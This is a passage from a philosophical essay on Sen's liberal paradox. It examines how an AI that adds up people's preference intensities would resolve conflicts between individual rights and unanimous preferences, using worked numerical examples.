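An AI that only added up satisfaction would avoid the circle. If each man's best option is worth 3 to him, his second 2 and his worst 1, managing the brother totals 5, managing nobody 4 and managing the neighbour 3, so the AI would manage the brother against his will. Sen's theorem therefore doesn't show that adding up preferences is incoherent, but it does mean that an AI can't always respect both rights and unanimous preferences. Its designers have to decide which takes priority. I would prioritize rights here, because the two men agree only about who should put up with something for the other's benefit.

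Critics have mostly attacked Sen's idea of liberalism rather than his proof. In his reply to Hillinger and Lapham, Sen points out that they accept the theorem as valid but deny that his condition captures liberalism. Using a different idea of freedom may not avoid the paradox. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, argues that a version of it also affects Pettit's idea of freedom, on which a person in another's power is unfree.

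The conflict does disappear when people affect one another only through their welfare levels and the system is well behaved. Ray and Vohra prove that in such cases, if nobody can do better by changing only their own action, no other combination of actions is better for everyone. For example, if the father switched to a hobby that gave him 1 instead of 2, his daughter's welfare would rise from 1.6 to 2, but his own would fall from 2.8 to 2.

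This result doesn't cover Prude or the brother. Prude cares about what Lewd reads, and the brother would object to his neighbour's guarantees however well the neighbour was doing.

### When a wish is outvoted

Suppose the brother's wish that other people's lives go unmanaged has an intensity of 10, and 100 people each want, with an intensity of 5, a guarantee that their children will recover from illness. If the AI provides the guarantees, the total is 500 − 10 = 490. If it doesn't, the total is −500 + 10 = −490. So the AI should provide the guarantees, even though this frustrates the brother.

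That leaves the AI's goal incomplete for him, because the AI can't give him everything he wants. The goal is still coherent, because it determines what the AI should do. His wish counts in that decision, even though it is outweighed. An AI has to disappoint people in this way whenever they want incompatible things, such as a quiet park and a football pitch on the same land.

The father and daughter pose a different kind of problem under the simple theory, because an AI can't determine how well off either of them is and so can't treat either as outvoted. Graded satisfaction makes their case an ordinary conflict. His satisfaction is 2.8 and hers is 1.6, so the AI can compare what it might do for each of them.

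The brother's wish could prevail if more than 50 people shared it just as strongly. The total would then favour withholding the guarantees from those 100 people, though that would be very hard on their children. If enough people wanted no such AI to exist, it should switch itself off, which would be a coherent way of satisfying their values. But if they want no such AI ever to have existed, only the people who decided to build it could have satisfied that wish.
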